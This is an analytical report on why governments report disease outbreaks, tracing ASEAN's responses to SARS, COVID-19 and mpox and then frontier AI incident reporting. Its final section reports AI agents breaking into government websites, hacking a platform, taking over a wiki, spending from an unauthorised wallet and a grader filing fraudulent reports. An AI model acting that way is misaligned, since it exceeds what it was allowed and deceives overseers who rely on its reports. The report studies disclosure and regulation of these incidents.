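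Malani and Laxminarayan also find that sanctions can encourage reporting if trading partners impose them on suspicion alone. A silent government then loses trade anyway, so it has less to protect. In the small model, if a silent state loses 30 from suspicion even without proof of an outbreak, the threshold for q falls from 0.53 to about 0.42. Japan's ban on Thai chicken seems to have worked this way. The Japan Times commentary *Thailand paying the price for flu coverup* (2004) credits the ban with shocking the Thai government out of its lax efforts. But a ban based on suspicion also harms countries that have no outbreak. The published version of the model (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) keeps the general point that not all sanctions discourage reporting.

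They also find that better tests can reduce reporting. When tests are reliable, trading partners react more strongly to a reported outbreak and worry less about countries that report nothing. Subsidies for surveillance don't change the decision to report, because the government makes it after the outbreak has been detected. The laboratories and training that ASEAN's partners have paid for may therefore give a government better information without changing what it tells its neighbours. This result is theoretical and depends on how strongly trading partners react.

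The main empirical test concerns meningitis in Africa. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports to WHO from 54 countries over two changes in policy. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, at a cost of about $55 each, and reportedly focused on travellers from countries with the disease. This gave countries a reason not to report outbreaks. In 1996 WHO and its partners created an incentive to report when they began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

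The number of countries reporting any cases changed as the theory predicts. Compared with the earlier trend, a further 5 per cent of countries stopped reporting each year under the Saudi rules, and about 6 per cent more began reporting each year once vaccine was available. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no significant change. Meningitis reports fell most among countries with a history of few cases, whose claims to have none were easier to believe.

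The evidence that help increases reporting is stronger than the evidence that sanctions reduce it. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a control, the increase after 1996 remained clear, but the earlier decline became smaller and only weakly significant. WHO also introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine scheme, and that method could explain some of the increase. The researchers argue that it should have helped most in the countries with many cases, whereas reporting rose most in the other countries. They acknowledge that they cannot prove causation. They suggest that incentives probably matter more in the long run than aid for surveillance, but they did not measure such aid.

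### Honest reports and their costs

Governments have good reason to fear how other countries will respond if they report an outbreak. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, which Malani and Laxminarayan say far exceeded the cost of the disease to its health and productivity. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa.

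Peru and South Africa nevertheless reported. South Africa could not have kept Omicron secret for long, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong were also finding it. Laos could not have hidden its first H5N1 case for long in 2007 either, because the patient was already in a Thai hospital. But Lao officials contacted Thailand before the test result came back, probably partly because they trusted their Thai counterparts, and the model does not include trust.

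The timing of the 2003–04 bird flu reports also fits the model, though loosely. South Korea, Vietnam and Japan all reported H5N1 in poultry before Thailand did. Japan was a large importer of chicken and had little export trade to lose. However, the dates do not show how long each government had known about the virus, so they can't establish which was the most open.

Thailand's behavior is hard to explain with this model. Thousands of birds were dying in plain view and opposition politicians were asking questions, so q must have been high, and under the model a government in that position should report. Ministers may have underestimated the risk, or hoped the deaths would stop before anyone confirmed the cause. The model also treats discovery as a single event, whereas a real government can wait another week while chicken sales continue, then decide again. Because nobody can observe the probability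 ministers had in mind, almost any decision can be made to fit the model afterwards.

Farmers, like states, must decide whether to report an outbreak. Thailand paid them the full value of slaughtered birds in the first wave of the epidemic and 75 per cent in the second. *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1, Thailand, 2004* suggests that this compensation encouraged large farms to report sick flocks at once, while villagers with a few dead chickens mostly did not bother to report them. Even with this underreporting, backyard chickens made up 56 per cent of the infected flocks that laboratories confirmed, so their true share was probably higher.

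## What happened during SARS, COVID-19 and mpox

This section looks at how ASEAN's members used their channels during SARS, COVID-19 and mpox. For each outbreak, it covers how fast the members learned of the danger, what they shared, what they did together, and whether the poorer members benefited. Between 2003 and 2024 the members became much quicker at passing on information, but they stayed slow at anything that required money, medicines or common border rules.

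| Question | SARS, 2003 | COVID-19 | Mpox, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast did members learn? | WHO's alert came after Singapore's first case | ABVC reports began in January 2020 | Notice within 24 hours of Thailand's confirmation |
| What did they share? | Contact points, a hotline and a form for case details | Weekly risk reports and officials' experience | A press release, risk reports and advice from Africa |
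| What did they do together? | Agreed on health screening for travellers | Bought some vaccine; kept separate border rules | Eight members joined a purchase of vaccines and drugs |
| Did poorer members benefit? | Offers of equipment and training | Equal shares of a small vaccine purchase | Small deliveries, some very late |

### SARS, 2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in southern China, in November 2002, but China did not report the disease to WHO until 11 February 2003, according to *Moving toward a common goal via cross-sector collaboration*. On 1 March a traveller returning from Hong Kong entered a Singapore hospital with the virus. WHO issued its global alert on 12 March. The outbreak spread through three of Singapore's hospitals and caused 238 cases and 33 deaths. Health workers made up 41 per cent of the cases.

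Southeast Asia's health ministers met their counterparts from China, Japan and South Korea in Kuala Lumpur on 26 April, 45 days after the alert. The joint statement from ASEAN+3 (2003) committed each country to name a contact point for routine exchanges and set up a hotline for emergencies. It also included a standard form for case details, which a government would send when a patient or their contacts had a significant link with another country. The ministers agreed to these measures "taking into consideration domestic situation, laws and health systems", a reservation much like the one in APHECS.

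The heads of government met in Bangkok three days later. Their declaration (ASEAN, 2003) created a ministerial task force and an information network for SARS, and called for standard health screening at borders. The leaders also promised to keep their borders open and asked other countries not to discourage travel to the region indiscriminately. They praised Vietnam as a good example of rolling back the disease, although it is the only one of the ten members not listed in the health ministers' statement.

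After the summit, Thai prime minister Thaksin told reporters that "the fear of SARS is worse than the disease itself". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asia Bands Together on SARS*, he presented the agreement as a way to restore the confidence of tourists and businesses. That goal gave members a reason to be open. The outbreak was already public knowledge in April 2003 and travellers were avoiding the whole region, so each member gained if its neighbours screened passengers and reported cases credibly. The following winter, by contrast, Thaksin's government could hope to protect chicken exports by keeping quiet about bird flu.

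The health ministers met again in Siem Reap, Cambodia, on 10–11 June. By then every health ministry had a contact point and the hotline was in place, according to ASEAN (2003). The ministers also asked China for better data, including when it isolated patients and how they had caught the virus. They declared ASEAN free of SARS because the region had isolated its last case on 11 May.

That was only 12 days after the Bangkok summit, so the joint measures can't explain much of the decline. Thailand's meeting on disease surveillance and Malaysia's first meeting on laboratories were even later, in late June and July. WHO nevertheless praised ASEAN's response as an example of effective international cooperation (Amaya and De Lombaerde, 2021, *Regional cooperation is essential to combatting health emergencies in the Global South*). ASEAN deserves credit for creating working channels within weeks,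 but individual countries had already done most of the work to contain SARS.

The benefits for poorer members were mostly promises. In 2003 the leaders welcomed a Japanese proposal to supply medical equipment to countries in need and asked experts to consider a health emergency fund. The ministers asked officials to consider setting up a regional centre for disease control, but ASEAN did not agree to create one, ACPHEED, until 17 years later. In April 2020 the leaders again agreed to explore a fund, which suggests the 2003 idea had produced nothing they could draw on.

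### What members shared during COVID-19

Indonesia's ABVC began sending weekly COVID-19 reports in January 2020 and has since produced hundreds of reports on virus outbreaks, according to Fulcrum's *Mpox*. Every member could read them, but Fulcrum gives only the month they began, so it is unclear whether health ministries learned anything from the first report that they had not already learned from WHO or the news. The EOC Network's speed is just as hard to judge because Bohari gives no date for its first COVID-19 alert.

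National officials met in March and April 2020 to compare their experience of prevention, screening and treatment, according to *Rapid response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. They also invited experts from China, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Doctors knew little about the disease in the early months, so these exchanges were probably more useful than they would have been for a familiar disease.

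Vietnam's prime minister, Nguyen Xuan Phuc, chaired the special summit by video on 14 April 2020, according to VietnamPlus' *Declaration of Special ASEAN Summit on Coronavirus Disease 2019* (2020). The leaders met 75 days after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, whereas in 2003 they had met 48 days after WHO's alert. In 2020 they promised to exchange information and agreed to strengthen early warning, coordinate health measures across borders, explore a response fund and cooperate on food supplies, according to *Dual Challenge of Cancer and COVID-19*. The 2003 declaration had already called for an early-warning system, better information sharing and harmonised screening.

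### Borders, trade and travel

Members coordinated much less when they had to change their own policies. On 24 March 2020 Vietnam, ASEAN's chair that year, stopped exporting rice to protect its food supply. Three weeks later its prime minister chaired the summit where members agreed to cooperate on food.

Governments also set their own border rules. Fulcrum's *Can a Regional Public Health Emergency Centre Work for ASEAN?* reports that some were slow to close their borders and had many cases and deaths, and argues that the uneven response damaged ASEAN's credibility. Amaya and De Lombaerde describe the consequences of uncoordinated closures across the Global South, including crowding in border cities and disorderly repatriation of foreigners. They do not separate Southeast Asia from other regions, so their account is weaker evidence about ASEAN than Fulcrum's.

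The leaders who kept borders open in 2003 faced a disease that was easier to control. SARS patients spread the virus mainly once they were visibly ill, so screening travellers could help. People could pass on COVID-19 before they had symptoms, when an airport temperature check would miss them. That gave governments a reason to close borders, but they could still have warned their neighbours first or agreed on common rules.

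Member states also reopened separately. In November 2020 their leaders announced a plan for common travel corridors, which would have let some travellers cross borders under agreed health rules, but most of the region began reopening without them. Cambodia and Thailand began to restore tourism in 2021. Singapore and Malaysia dropped pre-travel tests for vaccinated passengers in April 2022, and Indonesia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam followed in May. When the health ministers met in Bali that month, they were still discussing how to recognise one another's vaccine certificates, according to Fulcrum.

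### The response fund and the medical reserve

In 2020, an ASEAN working group on public health emergencies, which grew out of early efforts to coordinate the response, agreed to set up a shared fund called the COVID-19 ASEAN Response Fund. All members made an initial contribution, and Singapore added $100,000 that November, according to *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Written Replies to Parliamentary Questions* (Balakrishnan, 2021). Governments outside ASEAN also pledged money.

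On 18 February 2021 the members agreed to spend $10.5 million from the fund on vaccines and to divide the doses equally. Reports differ on how much the fund held. Viet Nam News wrote that it had received $15 million, while CAND's *ASEAN countries agree to spend 10.5 million USD buying COVID-19 vaccines* described a similar sum as commitments. The second wording is safer, since donors often pay after they pledge. Commitments later passed $20.8 million, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Nhan Dan. At that point ASEAN was still settling the terms on which UNICEF, the UN children's agency, would buy the vaccines.

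| Date | Progress of the vaccine purchase |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Members agree to spend $10.5 million |
| July 2021 | Singapore's foreign minister describes the purchase, led by Brunei, as under way |
| October 2021 | ASEAN expects the first batch by the end of the year |
| March 2022 | 139,230 Pfizer doses reach Cambodia |

Cambodia's doses arrived 13 months after the decision, according to UNICEF's *ASEAN restocks supply of Pfizer doses protecting Cambodians from COVID-19* (2022). Think Global Health reported that Thailand also received Pfizer vaccine through the fund.

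The purchase was small. An equal share of $10.5 million for each of ten members is $1.05 million. If Cambodia's shipment was its whole share, the price was about $7.54 a dose:

$1,050,000 ÷ 139,230 = $7.54

At that price the whole sum would buy about 1.4 million doses, enough for two doses each for about one in a thousand people in the region. By early August 2021 the United States alone had donated more than 23 million doses to the region, according to GMA News' *ASEAN to use response fund to buy COVID-19 vaccines for member countries*. Secretary-General Lim Jock Hoi named the United States and China as ASEAN's major suppliers.

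Equal shares also did little to correct inequality. A shipment the size of Cambodia's could give two doses to about 15 per cent of people in Brunei, one of the richest members, but only about 0.03 per cent of people in Indonesia. The formula was easy to agree on because it treated every government alike, but it didn't account for population, income or existing vaccine supply. In September 2026 Singapore's health minister, Ong, acknowledged that vaccines had been distributed unequally during the pandemic and said that many countries now wanted to make their own.

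In *Contribution to the COVID-19 ASEAN Response Fund*, the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund announced a second South Korean contribution, which it expected to pay for another round of vaccines. ASEAN also set up a regional reserve of medical supplies. Hanoi Times reported that ASEAN foreign ministers agreed in October 2021 to step up contributions to the reserve, so members were still building up the stock well into the pandemic's second year. Both announcements concern contributions, which are poor evidence of what reached hospitals.

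### Two readings of the COVID-19 response

Critics see ASEAN's response to COVID-19 as a failure of regional cooperation. Members closed and reopened borders separately, Vietnam halted a food export, and the shared vaccine purchase was late and tiny. Fulcrum contrasts this with ASEAN's talk of being "one community". Other regions also cooperated little. *Operationalising Regional Cooperation for Infectious Disease Control*, a review of regional disease bodies, describes responses around the world as "individual country-led efforts and minimal regional collaboration".

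A more favorable reading is that ASEAN provided useful technical cooperation under a weak mandate. ASEAN's *Adopted Joint Statement 16th AHMM* (2024) credits members with sharing information, exchanging expertise and strengthening laboratories. Health ministers wrote that statement about their own work, but outside researchers give it some support. *The Middle East and COVID-19* presents ASEAN's web page, which tracked cases and government measures across the region, as an example for the Middle East and North Africa, where cooperation was weaker. The page was a modest achievement, but a poor country with few analysts could use it.

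Each reading fits a different part of the response. Sharing weekly figures was easy for governments and did not limit what they could do next. Coordinating borders meant accepting a neighbour's judgement about risk, though ministers answered to their own voters or ruling parties. *Science is only half of it*, a study of experts' views on disease cooperation in ASEAN, makes the similar point that governments in general put domestic issues ahead of global commitments that win few votes.

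The vaccine purchase is a better test of the argument about weak mandates, because the members had already agreed to it and set aside the money. They still took more than a year to deliver Cambodia's doses. Some of the delay was beyond their control, because vaccines were scarce in 2021 and, as Think Global Health notes, hoarding by rich countries undermined the global scheme for sharing them. But the members chose how much to contribute, so a weak mandate doesn't explain why the purchase was so small.

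### Mpox: the alert and the missing case data

Mpox is a viral disease that causes fever and a painful rash. WHO declared it an international emergency in July 2022 and again on 14 August 2024, after a more dangerous strain called clade Ib spread in Africa.

During the first mpox emergency, officials tried to assemble a case series, meaning detailed records of every patient in the region. According to *ASEAN's response to mpox* (Rahman-Shepherd, Razavi and colleagues, 2025), some members found it difficult to supply this data because of concerns about security and patients' privacy. Formal notices also had to wait for approval. As a result, information sometimes arrived too late to act on. Rahman-Shepherd and colleagues recommend agreeing on rules for sharing data before an emergency.

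The alert in 2024 was much faster. Thailand reported its first imported case of clade Ib mpox on 22 August, and the EOC Network notified members through WhatsApp within 24 hours of Thai investigators confirming it. All the members attended an online meeting on 3 September, 12 days after Thailand reported the case and 20 days after WHO's declaration. There, the head of Africa CDC and Nigeria's mpox manager explained how their teams had handled the disease. A webinar for health officials is far easier to arrange than a leaders' summit, so comparing the dates overstates the improvement on 2003 and 2020.

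The WhatsApp notice was also an easy test, because the network was forwarding a press release that Thailand's health ministry had already chosen to issue. It shows that the network can reach every member within a day. It remains uncertain whether a government would use the same channel for an outbreak that it hadn't announced, or one whose cause it didn't know. The 2022 case series suggests that members would be slower to share anything more detailed than a press release.

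Most of this information comes from people involved in the response. The article by Rahman-Shepherd and colleagues is an opinion piece whose authors include an official of the ASEAN Secretariat and staff of the health ministries of Brunei, the Philippines and Thailand. Their account of the missing case data is more persuasive than their praise, because it reflects badly on their own side.

Two researchers outside those bodies, writing in Fulcrum, also give a fairly positive assessment. They call the response to mpox "more assured and united" than the one to COVID-19. WhatsApp was practical because health officials across the region already had it, but the researchers warn that using it creates risks to data security and could spread false information. They also note that limited money and staff constrain the ABVC's surveillance. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam each tightened their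 own border controls, as they had during COVID-19.

The ABVC's reports on mpox were useful but lacked the detail needed to explain ASEAN's high death rate. They recorded about 1,200 cases in ASEAN over 2023 and 2024 and a death rate of 1.52 per cent, compared with 0.41 per cent in Africa and 0.22 per cent worldwide. Patients in Southeast Asia may have been sicker, since the first person to die of mpox in Thailand had untreated HIV. Members may instead have missed many mild cases, which would make the disease look deadlier than it was. Patient records of the kind officials sought in 2022 would help show which explanation is right.

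As part of the mpox response, ASEAN's Health Cluster 2 worked with Thailand's health ministry and outside partners to develop rapid tests that distinguish one clade of the virus from another. A member state that can't sequence the virus could use such a test to tell whether it has the more dangerous clade.

### What the pooled purchase delivered

ASEAN used the COVID-19 fund again for mpox. Brunei proposed and led a one-off joint purchase of vaccines and antiviral drugs, and eight member states took part. Buying together can lower prices and spare small countries from negotiating alone. ASEAN found the money quickly, according to Rahman-Shepherd and colleagues, but the deliveries took much longer.

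Malaysia's health minister announced on 2 September 2024 that the country would receive vaccine and the antiviral drug tecovirimat through the fund, according to The Star's *Malaysia to receive mpox vaccines, says Dr Dzul* (2024). The vaccine arrived on 20 February 2025, six months after Thailand's first clade Ib case. The shipment contained 2,220 doses, enough for about 1,100 people, according to The Star's *Dr Dzul* (2025). Malaysia reserved them for people at high risk, such as close contacts of confirmed cases and health workers treating mpox patients.

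The Philippines obtained tecovirimat through the purchase in December 2024 and allocated 160 courses to hospitals. It secured 2,220 doses of mpox vaccine only in February 2026, a year after Malaysia did and five months after WHO ended the emergency. Philippine rules allowed emergency authorisation only for COVID-19 products, so regulators had no quick way to approve an mpox vaccine. The country had not treated the vaccine as urgent at first. In August 2024 its health secretary, Ted Herbosa, expected about 2,000 doses but said that other countries needed them more, according to the Philippine News Agency's *DOH seeks 2K vaccine doses vs. mpox* (2024).

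If all eight members received 2,220 doses each, the purchase would cover about 8,900 people at two doses per person. That could protect health workers and patients' contacts in a small outbreak but not a large one. In late August 2024, Indonesia ordered thousands of doses directly from Denmark. Larger members can often arrange their own supplies, so a joint purchase matters most to smaller ones.

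The delay in the Philippines shows that, besides pooling money, each country must have a legal way to accept the product. Rahman-Shepherd and colleagues identify differences between national drug regulators as an obstacle to joint buying. In 2025 Think Global Health reported that members had not decided whether to refill the fund, and warned that outside donors might be less willing to pay now that the COVID-19 emergency was over.

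### Outbreaks and exercises in 2025 and 2026

No outbreak since mpox has tested the region's arrangements as thoroughly. In 2025, deadly human bird flu cases surged in Cambodia, and chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, spread in Myanmar, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste. Think Global Health cites both as reasons for ASEAN to strengthen its cooperation but doesn't describe an ASEAN response to either.

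In January 2026 an outbreak of Nipah virus in West Bengal, India, caused alarm in Southeast Asia. Nipah kills more than 40 per cent of the people it infects. On 29 January Singapore announced temperature checks for passengers from affected areas, and Bali's airport tightened its screening the same day, according to VNA's *Southeast Asian nations step up health measures amid risk of Nipah virus* (2026). VNA reports these as separate national decisions. Officials may have been in touch privately, but the public response resembled the early responses to COVID-19 and mpox. In February Duke-NUS (2026), a medical school in Singapore, announced that its pathogen genomics programme was working with regional partners to coordinate laboratory preparations for Nipah.

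*Asian countries rehearse food incident response* (Whitworth, 2026) reports that all eleven ASEAN members, including Timor-Leste, met in Jakarta in July 2026 to rehearse their response to a cross-border food contamination emergency. Exercises can reveal outdated contact details and unclear roles. They strain cooperation less than a real incident does, because governments don't lose trade by reporting a simulated one.

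ASEAN's leaders and outside experts both think the channels need more work. In May 2026 the leaders stressed the need for a stronger EOC Network so that members could share information and coordinate better, Manila Bulletin (2026) reported. In September Zaleha Md Isa, a Malaysian professor, called for real-time shared surveillance, joint plans for rapid containment, pooled purchasing and medical stockpiles, according to The Star's *Asean needs joint system to contain health threats* (2026). ASEAN had already promised or tried versions of several of these measures.

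The health ministers took up one of them that month by endorsing a five-year plan for essential medicines, which includes pooled purchasing in both normal times and emergencies, according to Maisarah (2026). Unlike the one-off purchase for mpox, regular joint purchases would give regulators a chance to settle approval rules before the next outbreak.

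## How frontier AI incidents come to light and who must report them

The outbreaks in the earlier sections came to light because people or birds fell ill in the country that then had to decide whether to report. But the first sign of a frontier AI incident is often in a developer's logs abroad. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into an Australian government website. Australia's government learned of the breach only in September, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, told it.

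### Who can see an incident first

OpenAI may learn of an incident from several sources, each with different evidence. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, staff concerns, user complaints, notice from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off the company's platform.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs of what the model did, and often its written reasoning | Much of the effect on other people's systems |
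| Deployer | What goes into and comes out of its own product | The model's training and tests, or faults in other products |
| Affected organisation | The damage and its own server records | Which model was responsible, or whether AI was involved at all |
| User | A wrong or harmful answer | Whether other people received the same one |
| Researcher or journalist | Public traces, leaks and interviews | The company's logs |

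The developer has the best evidence about an incident but isn't always the first to notice it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its part five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

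Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that Reuters made the incident public and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards, although unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

A developer can also disclose an incident without revealing where it happened. Anthropic announced in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three entities. Smalley and Greig wrote in late September that Anthropic had not named the entities. A government reading the announcement could not tell whether any of them was in its territory.

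A country without a frontier developer may see only the effects of an incident. Suppose a hospital network in Laos finds that someone has copied files from its server. Its technicians can trace the requests to a cloud company's address, but they can't tell from the address whether a criminal or an AI model under test was responsible. The logs that would show this are in another country, and Laos would probably need that country's help to obtain them. A deployer could sometimes supply the missing information, but an agent that escapes from a developer's own tests has no deployer.

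Governments that host a developer have more power to investigate. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). But the company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear before an Australian parliamentary inquiry and sent his chief strategy officer instead.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

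Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system, and the agency Services Australia runs its statistics website. In November 2026 the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into the Medicare portal, where it retrieved public and non-public data and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Fortune that the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government had found evidence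 that the agent reached patients' records (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*).

The table uses Australian dates, so the breach falls on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The entries for contact with the signals directorate on 15 September and with OpenAI on 22 September come from the Guardian's reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises.

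| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
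| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling anyone in Australia. The news took another nine days to pass through the government to the prime minister's office.

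Nobody in Australia detected the breach of the Medicare portal during the 83 days before OpenAI's email, although Services Australia has a round-the-clock cyber security centre. On 24 July, five weeks after the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face incident and the risks of AI agents.

The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to review past training and evaluation, which led it to discover the Medicare breach. The review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age. Australia might have learned of the breach much later if Hugging Face had not caught the agents in its own systems.

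An OpenAI spokesperson first told Fortune that the company had not notified the government for three months because it did not know about the breach, but this explained only part of the delay. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI discovered the breach in August, then waited because it wanted to give a full account, and that it now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

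The government also contributed to the delay. OpenAI should have used a better contact than a public inbox, as Albanese complained, but the agency checked that inbox only once a day. A weekend then passed before staff began testing whether the weakness was real.

OpenAI also decided which incidents were serious. Its agents had visited the websites of three other bodies: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI judged the activity on the institute's site to be below its threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". Yet Information Age reports that the agent tried to reach non-public data there. A failed attempt may count as a near miss as the OECD uses the term, and an outside regulator might well have wanted to hear about it.

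### Which duty applied in Australia

Australia had no law that specifically required OpenAI to report the breach. Each company could decide for itself whether to tell a government, as the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) noted. General laws may still apply, and the law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might cover unauthorised access by AI. But privacy laws mainly protect personal information, and investigators had found no sign that the agent took any.

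The Australian government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That is more cautious than the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which suggests that mandatory reporting is settled. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check what the review concluded about the delay. Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027.

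Neither developer at the inquiry opposed mandatory reporting. Kwon supported it and, according to RYT9, said a clear law would spare companies from deciding alone whether to report. Anthropic's policy head for Australia and New Zealand was also open to a law. Its head of safeguards said Anthropic would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner", but this is untested because the company had found no breach of an Australian government site.

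### What OpenAI's 19 published cases can show

On 16 September 2026, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six case reports. A model is misaligned when it ignores its instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The voluntary framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

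By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. They date from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June and went undiscovered or undisclosed for months. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four most recently published. All four happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, which OpenAI classed as critical, a model bypassed access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website.

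OpenAI did not name that government in its report and did not immediately answer when Fortune asked which website it was. A health ministry in Manila or Jakarta could read the report and still not know whether the data were its own. OpenAI may have told the government privately. Public disclosure helps researchers understand how models misbehave, but an affected state needs a direct message that identifies its system.

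The 19 cases are good evidence that such incidents happen and that the developer can miss them for months, since a company has little reason to invent failures of this kind. But we can't tell from them how often incidents happen, because OpenAI chose what to look for and what to publish. Dividing 19 by billions of runs would only measure how often OpenAI publishes a case. The cluster in May and June may reflect a bad period for its models, or staff may have searched the records from those months most closely. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the review would go back to November 2025, so the count for earlier months could still rise.

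Comparing companies by their incident counts is just as risky. OpenAI had published 19 cases, while Anthropic had announced compromises of at least three entities. These figures don't show whose models are more dangerous, because the companies counted different things and may have searched with different effort. Penalising OpenAI for its longer list would also give other developers a reason to publish less.

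The search for incidents relies partly on AI models, which OpenAI uses as automated graders to score other models' work. In the hospital case, a grader did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem, and in the October case a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and blocked live internet access during training and evaluation. It says its current systems would have caught the Australian breach and alerted staff. If so, the 54-day detection gap should shrink, and the dates in future case reports will help to test that.

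### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

The main legal duties to report come from the European Union and a few American states. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

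| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US voluntary accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; the code is voluntary | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Commitments without legal force |
| Trigger | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | Serious safety incident involving a frontier model | No legal trigger |
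| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | No legal deadline |
| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in urgent cases | Office in the state's financial regulator | No legal recipient |
| Confidentiality | Reports go to authorities, not the public | Exempt from the public records law; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | State office issues annual reports | No legal rule |
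| Duty to tell foreign governments | None outside the EU | None | None | None in law |

Under the code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki case doesn't fit cleanly into any of these categories, because the agents filled a dormant site with posts and did no measurable harm. The rules could therefore leave unreported a model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone, even though such an escape may be an important warning.

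California's SB 53 did not cover a more serious case, the Hugging Face hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, calls the gap a mistake. SB 53 covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

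The Medicare breach can serve as a test of these rules. Suppose each deadline had applied and had started on 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident:

| Deadline | Report due | Days before OpenAI's actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 |

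Each of these laws would have shortened the time that OpenAI held the information, but not the 54 days before that, because a deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident puts no pressure on it to look for one. The reports would also have gone to officials in Albany, Brussels or Sacramento, and the laws would not have required those officials to tell the Australian government.

The breach probably would not have had to be reported in every jurisdiction. Nobody was hurt, so it fits California's definition poorly. The EU's five-day category is closer, but the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. This model was unreleased, so lawyers could dispute whether the duty applied.

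OpenAI's governance framework makes one company in the group responsible for complying with California's law and its Irish subsidiary responsible for the EU code. For other governments, staff consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". An ASEAN member would depend on that judgement to hear about an incident unless its own law required a report.

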